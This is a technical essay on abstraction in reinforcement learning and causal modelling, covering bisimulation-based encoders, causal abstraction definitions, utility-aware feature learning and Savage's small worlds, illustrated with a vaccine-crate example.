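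However, the estimate approaches an average over the hidden states, weighted by how often each one came up. The weights hardly matter if all the states in a cell are similar, but if they differ, as in the merged cell for fridge and shelf, the average depends on the policy no matter how much data the learner collects.

### Training an encoder

When observations are camera images, nobody can list or compare all the states, so researchers train an encoder, usually a neural network, to turn each observation into a short list of numbers called a code. Situations with the same code are in the same cell, and similar codes represent similar situations.

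Deep bisimulation for control (2021), an influential early method, uses the bisimulation metric as a training target. As *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) describes it, the method takes pairs of situations and adjusts the encoder to make the distance between their codes match the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next codes.

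In theory, this removes irrelevant noise. Let D be the largest distance between two states that differ only in noise. Their rewards are equal and their next states also differ only in noise, so D can be at most γ × D, which means it is 0. Bastankhah and colleagues found that trained encoders don't always remove it. They added five irrelevant random numbers to the observations of an agent in a two-dimensional maze. The codes were mostly insensitive to these numbers when the noise was drawn afresh at each step, but became much more sensitive to them when the noise at one step helped predict the noise at the next. The part of the system that predicts the next code had learned to predict the noise as well.

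*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh et al., 2026) trains an encoder without using distances. In its method, VIBES, one network predicts the reward from the current code and action, and a second predicts the next code from the same inputs. A third network, the adversary, predicts the next code from the whole history of observations and actions. If the adversary predicts better than the second network, the current code must lack something useful, and training adjusts the encoder to close the gap.

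Freed and colleagues prove that if the predictions can be made exact and the data cover every history and action, the best encoders group histories into a bisimulation. The proof doesn't show that the grouping is coarse, since an encoder that kept every detail would also produce a bisimulation. VIBES discards details because its codes have a limited size and a fixed amount of random noise, which together limit how much information they can carry. Because of the noise, the predictions can never be quite exact, so VIBES can only approach the case the theorem covers.

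They tested VIBES on six simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background, changing colours and a moving camera. The scores are average rewards per episode:

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, an earlier method based on bisimulation | 599 |
| VIBES trained to reconstruct images instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3, which also reconstructs images | 277 |
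| Deep bisimulation for control | 68 |

The adversary accounts for only part of this result, because VIBES without it still matches the best earlier method. The design of the network also matters, since VIBES scored 417 and DreamerV3 scored 277 with the same kind of training target. But changing the target from images to rewards and future codes made the largest difference.

In a second test, a robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. VIBES scored 562 and 757 on the two tasks, while DreamerV3, which has about three times as many parameters, scored 607 and 851. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with six runs each, the lack of significance is only weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

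The codes themselves differed more clearly. For each image of the cube task, Freed and colleagues found the five images from other episodes with the closest codes. These shared the original image's background 41% of the time for DreamerV3 and 8% for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the background would score about 1%, so VIBES had removed most, but not all, of the information about the background.

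### Longer actions and fewer distinctions

The information an encoder needs to keep also depends on how far ahead each decision reaches. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* gives the example of a driver, who needs to know which lane the car is in when deciding whether to turn left at the next junction. To choose a destination, the driver needs to know only roughly where the car is, because the skill of driving there includes choosing lanes.

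The paper defines bisimulation for skills, which are actions that last several steps. All states in a cell must allow the same skills, and each skill must have the same expected total reward and the same discounted chance of ending in each cell from all of those states. If a grouping works for some skills, it also works for longer skills made by joining them, because each part starts from a known cell. These longer skills therefore never need a finer grouping and may allow a coarser one.

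An experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze supports this. The encoder received 29 numbers describing the robot's position, joints and movement. With skills of 5 steps, one version's codes contained about 121 bits. With skills of 20 steps and a tighter limit, they contained about 56 bits. Yet a separate network could recover the robot's position more accurately from these smaller codes, explaining 98% of its variation instead of 90%. The codes for longer skills had lost detail about joint angles and speeds. The robot could still walk because the network that carries out each skill receives the full observation, but a planner that uses the codes can't take those details into account.

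On six harder navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the best of six methods that don't learn a model. Coarse codes are therefore good enough for useful planning on these tasks, though not for the best known results.

Keeping extra distinctions can also do harm. Mustakim and Lehnert use a version of the children's game "hot and cold", in which an agent on an endless grid learns only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal. Each cell of the abstraction is a sequence of recent moves and signals. They computed how often each action was best after each sequence for starts within three steps of the goal, then tested the resulting table from 50 steps away.

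Sequences of four moves gave the fewest mistakes. Shorter ones didn't contain enough information about the direction of the goal. Longer ones often had no entry in the table, because they couldn't occur so close to the goal, and the agent then moved at random. Part of this failure comes from the table's design, since an agent that fell back on the last four moves when it didn't recognise the last eight should do much better. But any learner that treats each cell separately will have this problem when it meets cells absent from its training.

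### When the reward changes

An encoder trained towards bisimulation keeps the information that current or future reward depends on and may discard the rest. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this with deep bisimulation for control in their maze. The reward first depended on the agent's distance from a fixed point, so the agent's x and y coordinates both mattered. When they then trained with a reward that depended only on how close x was to a target value, the resulting codes were much less sensitive to y.

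This is one test in one environment, but the theory predicts the same thing. If x and y change independently, an exact bisimulation for the second reward merges all states with the same x. If walls block some routes, y affects how quickly the agent can reach the target, so an exact bisimulation must keep some information about y.

Losing a distinction that the reward doesn't use is harmless until someone corrects the objective. Suppose a clinic trains an encoder on photographs of crates, with a reward for usable vaccine, and the codes leave out label colour. The supplier then reports that the crates with red labels contain the wrong vaccine, so a usable red crate should now score 0. Usable red and blue crates have the same code, so any score based on the code will be the same for both. If half of the usable crates are red, retraining only the part that predicts rewards will give every usable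 crate a score of 0.5. The clinic will then have no preference for blue crates over red ones, and the remaining prediction errors will look random.

Freed and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say the encoder must be retrained when the reward changes. The clinic can do that if it still has the photographs, but not if it stored only the codes. In practice, a trace of the colour may survive in the codes, as some of the background did in the robot-arm test. A new reward predictor could learn to use a strong trace, but the noise that limits a code's capacity can hide a weak one.

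Sparse rewards, which are almost always zero, can lead an encoder to merge states that should stay apart, even when the objective is correct. Suppose the clinic gets a reward of 1 if the crate is usable on day 30 and nothing before then. With γ = 0.9, a usable crate and a spoiled one are at most 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04 apart on day 0. An exact bisimulation still separates them, but an encoder that ignores distances below 0.05 does not. If no crate has reached day 30 yet, every reward in the data is zero, and an encoder that gives every crate the same code fits the data perfectly.

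Mustakim and Lehnert describe a similar collapse in a corridor with a reward at the left end. If their errors are weighted by the visits of a policy that always walks right, the agent only ever receives zero reward, so merging the whole corridor into one state counts as a valid abstraction. A policy that walks left reaches the reward, which prevents the collapse.

One response is to train for many rewards at once. In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, the network that predicts rewards receives the current goal as input but the encoder does not, so one set of codes has to work for every goal used in training. For the clinic, adding an auditor's reward for red labels would turn the three cells into six, since each can contain red or blue crates. Each additional unrelated two-valued feature doubles the number of cells but adds only one bit to the code. This method preserves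 only the distinctions that some training reward depended on, so the designers would have to think of label colour before the recall.

Another approach, from Bastankhah and colleagues, trains encoders without rewards. It uses empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The agent learns a varied set of skills, and the encoder keeps the information that helps identify which skill led to which outcome. In three environments, the encoders' outputs were about a thousand times more sensitive to the features that mattered for control than to added noise.

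They prove that these codes can keep every feature relevant to control, provided that those features change deterministically and that any two situations can be reached from a common starting point in a fixed number of steps. Without such conditions, the codes can miss some of these features. In one example, two states offer the same three actions. Two of the actions lead with certainty to different outcomes, which are the same in both states. The third leads randomly to one of those two outcomes, with probabilities of 20% and 80% in one state and 50% each in the other. An agent that maximises empowerment never uses the third action, so its codes merge the two states.

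Empowerment also excludes anything that the agent can't influence and that doesn't affect what the agent can influence. For the clinic, this might include whether today's patients are allergic to the vaccine, which could matter more than anything about the crate. VIBES had its largest success on a task in which an arm has to reach a randomly placed target, where it scored 930 and the best earlier method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for this success. The arm's movements don't affect the target, so methods that focus on what the agent controls tend to neglect it, even though it determines the reward.

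A model can also learn to predict everything it sees, independently of any reward. Freed and colleagues note that large models of this kind, trained on unlabelled video, avoid the need to relearn but require much more data and many more parameters. On the tap task in their robot-arm experiments, DreamerV3 scored 851 with 10.5 million parameters but only 105 with 0.7 million. A model that is too small has to leave something out, and training it to reproduce images favours whatever fills most of the picture. In the cube task, DreamerV3's closest matches often showed the same room with the arm and the cube in different positions. A clinic's model might similarly reproduce the wall behind the crate but lose the colour of the label.

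## Causal models at two levels

To choose an action, people have to predict what would happen if they took it. A coarse model used alone has to predict this from its own variables, which works only if each coarse action has a definite effect.

A structural causal model represents such effects with two kinds of variable. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, and a context is one full set of those values. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value from the other variables.

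For the clinic, the endogenous variables are the crate's location, condition and label colour. One exogenous variable is the crate's hardiness. Suppose 40% of crates survive the night anywhere, 50% survive only in the fridge, and 10% spoil wherever they are. The equation for condition gives "usable" if the crate can survive anywhere, or if it can survive only in the fridge and is kept there.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting location to "fridge" makes the crate usable with probability 0.9, and setting it to "shelf" makes it usable with probability 0.4, as before. Replacing the contents in the morning sets condition to "usable" without moving the crate, because condition does not appear in the equation for location.

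A model also needs a list of permitted interventions, the ones that people can carry out or care about. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes a room where someone can remove either of two light bulbs but can't reach the switch. The model of this room therefore permits setting a bulb to dark but not to lit.

### Total cholesterol

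Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. They tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered the total, but some experiments found that a higher total led to more heart disease and others found that it led to less.

Rubenstein and colleagues say the conflict arises because total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds. They cite the American Heart Association for the view that low-density lipoprotein (LDL) is bad for the heart and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) is good for it.

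An invented example shows how this affects a decision. A patient has an LDL level of 100, an HDL level of 50 and a 10% risk of heart disease. Each extra unit of LDL adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and each extra unit of HDL subtracts 0.1. Utility is 1 without heart disease and 0 with it.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 100 | 50 | 150 | 10% | 0.90 |
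| raises LDL | 130 | 50 | 180 | 13% | 0.87 |
| raises HDL | 100 | 80 | 180 | 7% | 0.93 |

"Set the total to 180" has no definite expected utility, and it could be better or worse than doing nothing. A larger trial wouldn't determine which, because its result would depend on which diets the researchers used. The problem would remain even if HDL had no effect on the heart, since the two kinds of cholesterol would still differ in their effects on it.

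Adding variables together is safe when they all have the same effect. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, where averages can replace the detailed causes and effects if each cause has the same total effect. Total cholesterol, for example, would be a good coarse variable if a unit of LDL and a unit of HDL did equal harm.

### Exact transformations and τ-abstractions

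Rubenstein and colleagues define an exact transformation using the abstraction map, written τ, and a second map, ω, which sends each permitted detailed intervention to a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if, for every permitted intervention i and every coarse state z,

P(z | do(ω(i))) = Σ P(s | do(i)), summing over the detailed states s with τ(s) = z.

Here "do" marks an intervention, and the left side comes from the coarse model and the right side from the detailed one. Translating an intervention into the coarse model and then predicting its result must give the same probabilities as predicting the result in the detailed model and then grouping it. Total cholesterol fails this test because both diets translate to "set the total to 180", and the coarse model can't give that intervention a risk of both 13% and 7%.

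The map ω has to reach every coarse intervention and preserve order. Preserving order means that if one intervention includes another, its translation includes the other's translation. Rubenstein and colleagues show why this is needed with an example of two quantities that sum to 0 when nobody intervenes. Without the order requirement, "do nothing" could translate to "set the sum to 0", and the coarse model would represent an untouched system as one that somebody had altered.

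Beckers and Halpern argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) that this definition accepts too much. Under it, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible context and allows only the "do nothing" intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which a coarse model still qualifies after losing one of its causal links.

Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples works like a switch and a lamp. In one model, the switch controls the lamp, and the permitted interventions set the switch. In the other, the two are independent, and the permitted interventions set both on or both off. If "turn the switch on" translates to "turn both on" and vice versa, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though the switch affects the lamp in only one of them.

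Their alternative, τ-abstraction, uses τ to determine how interventions translate. To translate "move the crate to the fridge", take every detailed state in which the crate is in the fridge and find its coarse state. If these are exactly the coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the translation is to set those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation, and the model can't permit it. Every coarse state must also correspond to at least one detailed state, and the two models must agree in every context u:

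τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

M_L(u, i) is the state the detailed model reaches in context u under intervention i. M_H is defined the same way for the coarse model, and τ_U translates contexts.

If the clinic drops label colour from its model, "move the crate to the fridge" keeps its meaning. "Paint the label blue" translates to "do nothing", because it leaves every combination of location and condition possible. This translation is correct, since paint affects neither location nor condition. In the cholesterol model, setting LDL alone has no translation, because total cholesterol still depends on HDL.

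Whether a coarse model qualifies can depend on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern reduce an object's velocity, height and mass to its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass translates to "do nothing" in the coarse model, because a suitable velocity and height could still produce any pair of energies. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies, so the coarse model is wrong about this intervention. The model qualifies if the only allowed interventions set all three variables together.

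Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction constructive when each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed variables, and they expect this kind to be the most useful in practice. In one of their examples, 99 voters in three groups of 33 vote on a proposal, and a campaign can run either or both of two adverts. The coarse model records how many votes each group casts for the proposal and which side wins. It can predict the effect of an advert, but it has no intervention that corresponds to changing one person's vote.

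*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that many definitions of causal abstraction are versions of one equation, including those based on interchange interventions, which researchers use to test neural networks. Lorenz and Tull report that there is no consensus about which definition suits which situation. The choice matters little for ranking a fixed list of interventions, because every τ-abstraction gives an exact transformation for any probabilities over the detailed contexts.

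### From matching effects to matching preferences

Suppose the coarse model is an exact transformation and utility depends only on the coarse variables, so that u(s) = v(τ(s)) for every detailed state s. The expected utility of a permitted intervention i is then

Σ P(s | do(i)) × u(s) = Σ P(z | do(ω(i))) × v(z),

where the left sum runs over detailed states and the right sum over coarse ones. To get from left to right, group the detailed states by coarse state. Utility is the same throughout each group, so it can multiply the group's total probability, and the definition of an exact transformation equates that total with the coarse model's prediction. Every permitted intervention therefore has the same expected utility at both levels, and the two models rank all of them alike.

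The condition on utility is the measurability condition again. The condition on effects is needed because the coarse model now has to supply the probabilities itself. To see that neither is enough alone, let the clinic's staff move the crate to the fridge, move it to the shelf, replace its contents in the morning, or do nothing:

| Variables in the coarse model | Are its predictions correct? | Do they determine utility? |
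|---|---|---|
| condition | no | yes |
| location | yes | no |
| location and condition | yes | yes |

If the coarse model includes only the crate's condition, both moves translate to "do nothing", because the crate could still be usable or spoiled after either. The model then assigns both moves the same probability of "usable", which can't be right for both. Other translations wouldn't help, because the only other coarse interventions make the crate certainly usable or certainly spoiled.

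If the coarse model records only location, replacing the contents translates to "do nothing", and the model correctly predicts that the crate will stay where it is. But the coarse state is "shelf" whether or not staff have replaced the contents, and a crate on the shelf is worth 1 if they have and 0.4 on average if they haven't.

The two conditions together are sufficient but not necessary. If staff can only move the crate, location alone is enough, because each place has a fixed mix of usable and spoiled crates.

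This also shows when Beckers and Halpern's objection to exact transformations matters. An exact transformation is enough for ranking the interventions on its list, however short. In the lamp example, someone who wants light can use either model to choose between the interventions it permits. But only the model with the causal link can predict the result of turning on only the switch, so the choice of model matters once that intervention is an option.

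### Approximate matches

Few coarse models match a detailed model exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but very useful for predicting and controlling them. The paper extends τ-abstraction to cover approximate matches.

Suppose utility is a function v of the coarse variables alone. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest values of v, and let ε be the coarse model's largest error in the probability of any set of coarse states under any permitted intervention. Then each expected utility computed from the coarse model is within εR of the true one, so a decision-maker who picks the intervention with the highest computed value loses at most 2εR in expected utility compared with the best permitted intervention.

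Suppose the clinic's model has location and condition as variables, but predicts that 85% of crates survive in the fridge and 45% on the shelf. If those are the only two moves, ε is 0.05, R is 1 and the largest possible loss is 0.1. The predicted difference of 0.40 is larger than that, so the ranking must be right. If utilities within a coarse state also differ by up to d, and the model uses the midpoint of their range, the bound on the loss becomes d + 2εR.

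The error has to be small under interventions, not just in past records, which can mislead if staff move spoiled crates to the shelf.

### Averaging over an ambiguous intervention

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives ambiguous interventions a definite meaning. In its example, two insurance companies sell three plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3 and 10% under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, so an analyst groups the plans by price.

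"Give the customer a cheap plan" succeeds 90% of the time with plan 1 and 10% of the time with plan 2. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as choosing between the two plans in the proportions the company already uses. The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so the success rate for its cheap plans is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company has the opposite proportions, so its rate is 0.26.

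This interpretation changes the causal structure. In the detailed model, the company makes no difference once we know the plan. In the coarse model, the company still matters after we know the plan is cheap, because it is evidence about which cheap plan the customer has. An analyst who kept the old diagram would wrongly conclude that the companies' cheap plans are equally good. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding the missing arrows and prove that the new diagram has exactly the right constraints. They also show how to build a coarse model from a detailed one so that both give the same answer to every question, including those about what would have happened otherwise, provided we interpret coarse interventions in this way.

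The averages are useful for predicting what happens to customers if the companies keep selling plans as they do now, but less useful to a customer who can pick a plan. Suppose a successful claim is worth 1, a cheap plan costs 0.05 and the expensive plan costs 0.10. Plan 1 is then worth 0.85 and plan 3 is worth 0.80. In the coarse model, a cheap plan from the first company is worth only 0.69, so a customer using that model buys plan 3 and misses the best option. The averages would also become wrong if a company changed its mix of plans.

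### Grouping by effect and grouping by utility

So far someone has chosen the coarse variables by hand, but causal feature learning (CFL), a method by Chalupka and colleagues, finds them from data. It merges two causes if they give every effect the same probability, and two effects if every cause makes them equally probable. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that this can merge things people need to distinguish and separate things they don't. They propose pragmatic causal feature learning (PCFL), which also uses a utility function.

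Their main example concerns smoking and age at death. Each entry below gives a probability, with the utility of that combination of habit and age in brackets. The last column gives the expected utility.

| Habit | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1,100) | 0.698 (2,100) | 0.026 (2,150) | 1,772 |
| other brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1,050) | 0.702 (2,050) | 0.024 (2,145) | 1,729 |
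| no smoking | 0.001 (−1,000) | 0.05 (1,000) | 0.948 (2,000) | 0.001 (2,050) | 1,947 |

CFL merges death before 50 with death at 90 or later because the two are equally probable in every row. It keeps the two kinds of cigarette apart because their probabilities differ slightly.

Merging the ages doesn't affect the choice among these three habits. Under each habit, half of the deaths in the merged group are early and half are late, so using the group's average utility for that habit gives the right total. For Marlboro, the average is 600. But if a new treatment let every Marlboro smoker who would have died before 50 live past 90, expected utility would rise by about 81. The probability of the merged group would stay at 0.052, so the coarse model would show no benefit.

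PCFL merges two effects only if they have equal utility under every cause, so it keeps all four age groups. For causes, its formal definition puts the options with the highest expected utility in one group and the rest in another. Smoking Marlboro and smoking other brands both have lower expected utility than not smoking, so PCFL merges them.

This grouping keeps the best option but loses the ranking of the others. Someone who is going to smoke anyway can't use the merged model to choose between the two kinds of cigarette, whose expected utilities are 1,772 and 1,729. A habit with an expected utility of zero would also join their group, because the definition ignores how much worse an option is than the best one.

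Kinney and Watson's program avoids this problem by estimating each cause's expected utility and merging causes with equal estimates. In a simulation with 10,000 samples, the cause could be −2, −1, 1 or 2, with expected utilities of 2.25, 4.50, 7.50 and 2.25 respectively. The program merged −2 with 2 and kept the others separate, which preserved the whole ranking. The formal definition would have merged −2, −1 and 2. CFL merged −1 with 1 because they had the same effects, so it no longer distinguished the best option, 1, from −1. This could happen because utility in the simulation depended on the cause as well as the effect.

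These estimates come from observations, so a hidden common cause can distort them. Kinney and Watson therefore suggest grouping causes by their observed expected utility and then running one experiment per group. They prove that this fails only on a measure-zero set of probability distributions, which roughly means only by exact coincidence. The guarantee is weak, because exact ties in observed expected utility are just as rare. A program that works from data has to merge near-ties, which the proof doesn't cover.

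They also tested both methods on 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-temperature readings from the equatorial Pacific. CFL found four wind patterns, including a westerly one that causes El Niño's warm water and an easterly one that causes La Niña's cold water. For PCFL, they invented an agent that strongly preferred temperatures near 26°C. The only distinct wind pattern PCFL found was an extreme version of the westerly one, which led mostly to temperatures the agent disliked. Since the preference was arbitrary, the test shows that the groups depend on the objective, but not that they would be useful to anyone studying the climate.

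Kinney and Watson consider the objection that PCFL discovers nothing about the world and merely "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent". They reply that all scientific discovery depends on goals, including the discovery of which coarse categories matter. The objection is right about effects, which PCFL groups using only the utility function, but wrong about causes, because nobody can work out from a preference for 26°C which winds produce it. However, PCFL's groups may be useless for a different objective, whereas CFL's groups of causes work for any objective that depends only on the effect.

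### How causal knowledge limits a utility function

A causal model can also help people decide which parts of a utility function to reconsider. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, gives the example of a headache pill. Its value depends on whether you have a headache, because you believe it relieves headaches. If you learn it has no effect, its value should no longer depend on whether you have one.

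Vassend defines the added value of x, given y, as u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y). The proposed condition is that once we fix a variable's direct effects, its added value can depend only on its causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction, which is more likely in patients with a certain risk factor. The risk factor matters when a doctor doesn't know how the patient will react. Once we fix the symptom relief and the reaction, the risk factor no longer affects the antibiotic's added value.

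The condition applies only if the model includes every shared effect of any two variables. Someone might judge the value of orange juice independently of their medication, then learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. The model has to include this side effect before the condition can hold.

Under this condition, total utility is the sum of each variable's added value given its direct effects. This can greatly reduce the number of judgements people have to make. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each with at most two direct effects, they need at most 20 × 2³ = 160 judgements instead of one for each of 1,048,576 combinations. If the variables form a chain of states over time and each has its own reward, the sum becomes a recursion like the Bellman equation.

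Changes to the model then require only local revisions. Suppose doctors find a way to prevent the adverse reaction directly. Its former causes, including the antibiotic and the risk factor, no longer affect it, so only their added values need revising. If researchers discover a new shared effect, people have to judge its value and reconsider only the added values of its direct causes.

Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions. One, taken from causal decision theory, is that the value of an intervention should depend only on its causal effects. Some reasonable preferences don't fit. A collector may value a pair of antique candlesticks at more than twice the value of one, without expecting owning both to cause anything further. Adding a variable for "complete pair" would make the values add up, but owning both candlesticks doesn't cause the pair to be complete, because these are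 two descriptions of the same fact. Vassend claims only that rational decisions should often respect the condition, which the example doesn't contradict.

### Grouping states by what guarantees a property

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) starts with a yes-or-no property, such as whether an electric taxi runs out of battery. The method calculates the best achievable probability for every state and marks the states above or below some threshold. It then searches for causes, defined as minimal sets of conditions on the variables that guarantee a state is marked. States that satisfy the same causes go in the same cell.

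For the crate that staff can move once a day, let the property be that the vaccine eventually spoils. If staff make the best choices, the probability of this is 0 for a usable crate in the fridge, 0.5 for a usable crate on the shelf and 1 for a spoiled crate. If we mark the states with a probability below 0.5, the only cause is "usable and in the fridge". Neither condition is enough alone, and label colour is irrelevant. This separates usable crates in the fridge from all other crates. Schmidt and colleagues also require states that already have the property to be separate from those that don't, which splits off the spoiled crates and gives the same three cells as the bisimulation.

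In general there is no such match, because these causes are logical conditions and don't describe the effects of actions. Two states can satisfy the same causes and still respond differently to the same action. Schmidt and colleagues therefore compare three ways to give a cell its transition probabilities. The first averages over the cell's states. The second uses the range from lowest to highest probability. The third is a game in which an opponent picks one of the cell's states and the agent then chooses an action.

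Averaging does not guarantee an upper or lower bound on the true value. In one example, the best probability of reaching a target is 0.6, but averaging gives 0.5 under one grouping and 1 under another. Ranges and games give a worst case and a best case, and the true value always lies between them.

When we merged fridge and shelf into "usable", the average chance of spoiling was 0.25 a day, so the averaged model predicts that every crate will eventually spoil, whatever staff do. If we use ranges instead of averages, the daily chance is from 0 to 0.5 and the chance of eventually spoiling is from 0 to 1. The second range is too wide to guide a choice, but staff can see from it that they need a finer model.

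Schmidt and colleagues tested their methods on standard problems with around ten thousand states. Grouping states by a single set of causes left less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 problems. Repeating this for successive sets of states gave larger models but better results, with narrow ranges on 10 of the 14 problems and good policies on 5. Dropping whole variables, a common alternative, made no difference on 38% of the problems because every variable mattered somewhere. Averaging often produced nearly optimal policies but sometimes very bad ones, and games gave the best results overall.

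The main drawback is that someone has to solve the detailed model before simplifying it, and on larger problems the search for causes sometimes ran past its 12-hour limit. Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid this by finding causes in a small version of a problem and reusing them in versions with up to about a million states. The abstract models stayed below 20% of the original size. Some of their policies were close to optimal, but on other problems the resulting policy was the worst possible.

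## Carrying an objective into a finer model

The examples so far have mostly started with a detailed model and simplified it. People often have to start with a coarse model instead and add distinctions as they learn more. Suppose the manager who valued "arrived" at 0.8 and "did not arrive" at 0 has left, and the staff want to split "arrived" into "arrived usable" (80% of past deliveries) and "arrived spoiled".

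Let a be the utility of a usable delivery and b the utility of a spoiled one. If 0.8 was the average utility of a delivery, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.8.

One equation can't determine two numbers. Utilities of 1 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 0.8 and 0.8, or 0.75 and 1. With the first pair, only usable vaccine has value. With the second, any delivery is as good as any other. The third might suit a clinic that gets a generous refund for spoiled crates. The pairs lead to different choices between the lorry, which delivers 90% of the time with a third of its crates usable, and the cold van, which delivers 60% of the time with every crate usable:

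| Utility if usable | Utility if spoiled | Lorry | Cold van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 | 0.45 |

The equation is also less informative than it looks, because the old model has only two outcomes and any positive number could replace the 0.8 without changing any choice. The old ranking implies only that an 80/20 mix of usable and spoiled deliveries is better than no delivery. A third outcome, worth 0.5, would give the 0.8 more meaning but would still leave one number undetermined. In general, splitting an outcome into k parts leaves k − 1 numbers undetermined.

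One new judgement would be enough. Suppose staff are indifferent between a delivery that is sure to be spoiled and a probability p of a usable one, with no delivery otherwise. Then b = p × a, and the equation gives a = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2p). Staff don't need an exact p to choose between the couriers. The van is better if they prefer an even chance of a usable delivery to a delivery that is sure to be spoiled.

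The manager's reasons might supply that judgement, which the old model can't. If a note shows that 0.8 was the share of usable crates, the utilities must have been 1 and 0. Without such a note, staff have to ask whether the manager already had more detailed preferences, whether a consistency rule settles the question, or whether they have to decide afresh.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage's theory assumes that the detailed preferences exist. He imagined a "grand decision" in which a person chooses once and for all how to live, using a description of the world that omits nothing relevant. Everyday decisions take place in small worlds, which are coarsenings of larger ones. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes Savage's account that a small world is derived from a larger one by neglecting some distinctions between states.

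An outcome in Savage's small world stands for an option in the grand world. "Arrived" is a gamble over everything that might follow a delivery, and its utility is the expected utility of that gamble. Usable and spoiled deliveries therefore already have utilities, and splitting "arrived" into the two only makes those utilities explicit.

A small world can have a consistent ranking of options and still misrepresent the grand world. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be hot or cool. Every crate that arrives on a cool day is usable, but only half of those that arrive on a hot day are. A usable crate is worth 1 and a spoiled one 0. An order for one crate that arrives only if tomorrow is cool has an expected value of 0.5, and one that arrives only if tomorrow is hot has an expected value of 0.25.

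In the small world, "arrived" must have the same utility on both days. A utility of 0.75 gives the correct scores if the probability of a cool day is 2/3, because 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5 and 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25. Savage called a model like this a pseudo-microcosm. It fits the person's preferences perfectly, but unlike in a real microcosm, its probabilities differ from those of the grand world. The error does harm when someone uses a weather forecast to correct the probability to 1/2. Both orders then score 0.375, and the clinic loses its reason to prefer the cool-day order.

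Savage thought his theory could be realistic only if some everyday decisions reproduce the grand one "in microcosm". But Modica quotes him admitting that his solution was unsatisfactory, because nobody could verify it without "taking the grand world much too seriously". In the crate example, staff have the same difficulty. They can't check whether "arrived" is worth the same on hot and cool days without thinking about usable and spoiled deliveries separately, and by then they already have the finer model.

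*Bounded rationality and small worlds* (Grant and Quiggin, 2008) gives conditions under which the best choice in a small world remains part of the best plan in the large one. Let v be the utility that depends only on things the person has considered, and w the utility that depends only on things they haven't. Total utility must have the form v + w + kvw, where k is a constant and both 1 + kv and 1 + kw are positive. If k is not zero, the events the person has considered must also be statistically independent of those they haven't.

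To see why independence matters, suppose an old fridge keeps a crate of vaccine usable with probability 1 on cool days and 0.7 on hot days, while an insulated chest does so with probability 0.8 on any day. If hot and cool days are equally likely, the fridge is better, at 0.85 to 0.80. Staff then realise that an outbreak would triple the value of usable vaccine. If outbreaks are equally likely in any weather, the fridge is still better. If they happen on every hot day and never on cool days, the chest is better, because it scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.60 and the fridge scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 3 = 1.55. Grant and Quiggin give conditions under which a small world is safe, but nobody can check those conditions for possibilities they have never thought of.

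Modica's alternative doesn't need the grand world. People may suspect that their model leaves something out, so they distinguish an outcome from an option that merely appears to guarantee it. They prefer a good outcome to the option that appears to guarantee it. If the outcome is bad, they prefer the option, because something unforeseen might improve matters. In Modica's formula, the option's utility lies between the outcome's utility and a neutral outcome's. Suppose a usable crate is worth 1, a spoiled crate 0 and the neutral outcome 0.5, and the person's trust in the model is 0.8. An option that appears to guarantee a usable crate is then worth 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and one that appears to guarantee a spoiled crate is worth 0.1. The formula allows for missing distinctions, but it doesn't help anyone assign utilities once they discover one.

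### Small worlds as constructions

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small worlds in which they make these judgements. On this view, an expected utility analysis is only an argument that compares a decision with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may not be convincing.

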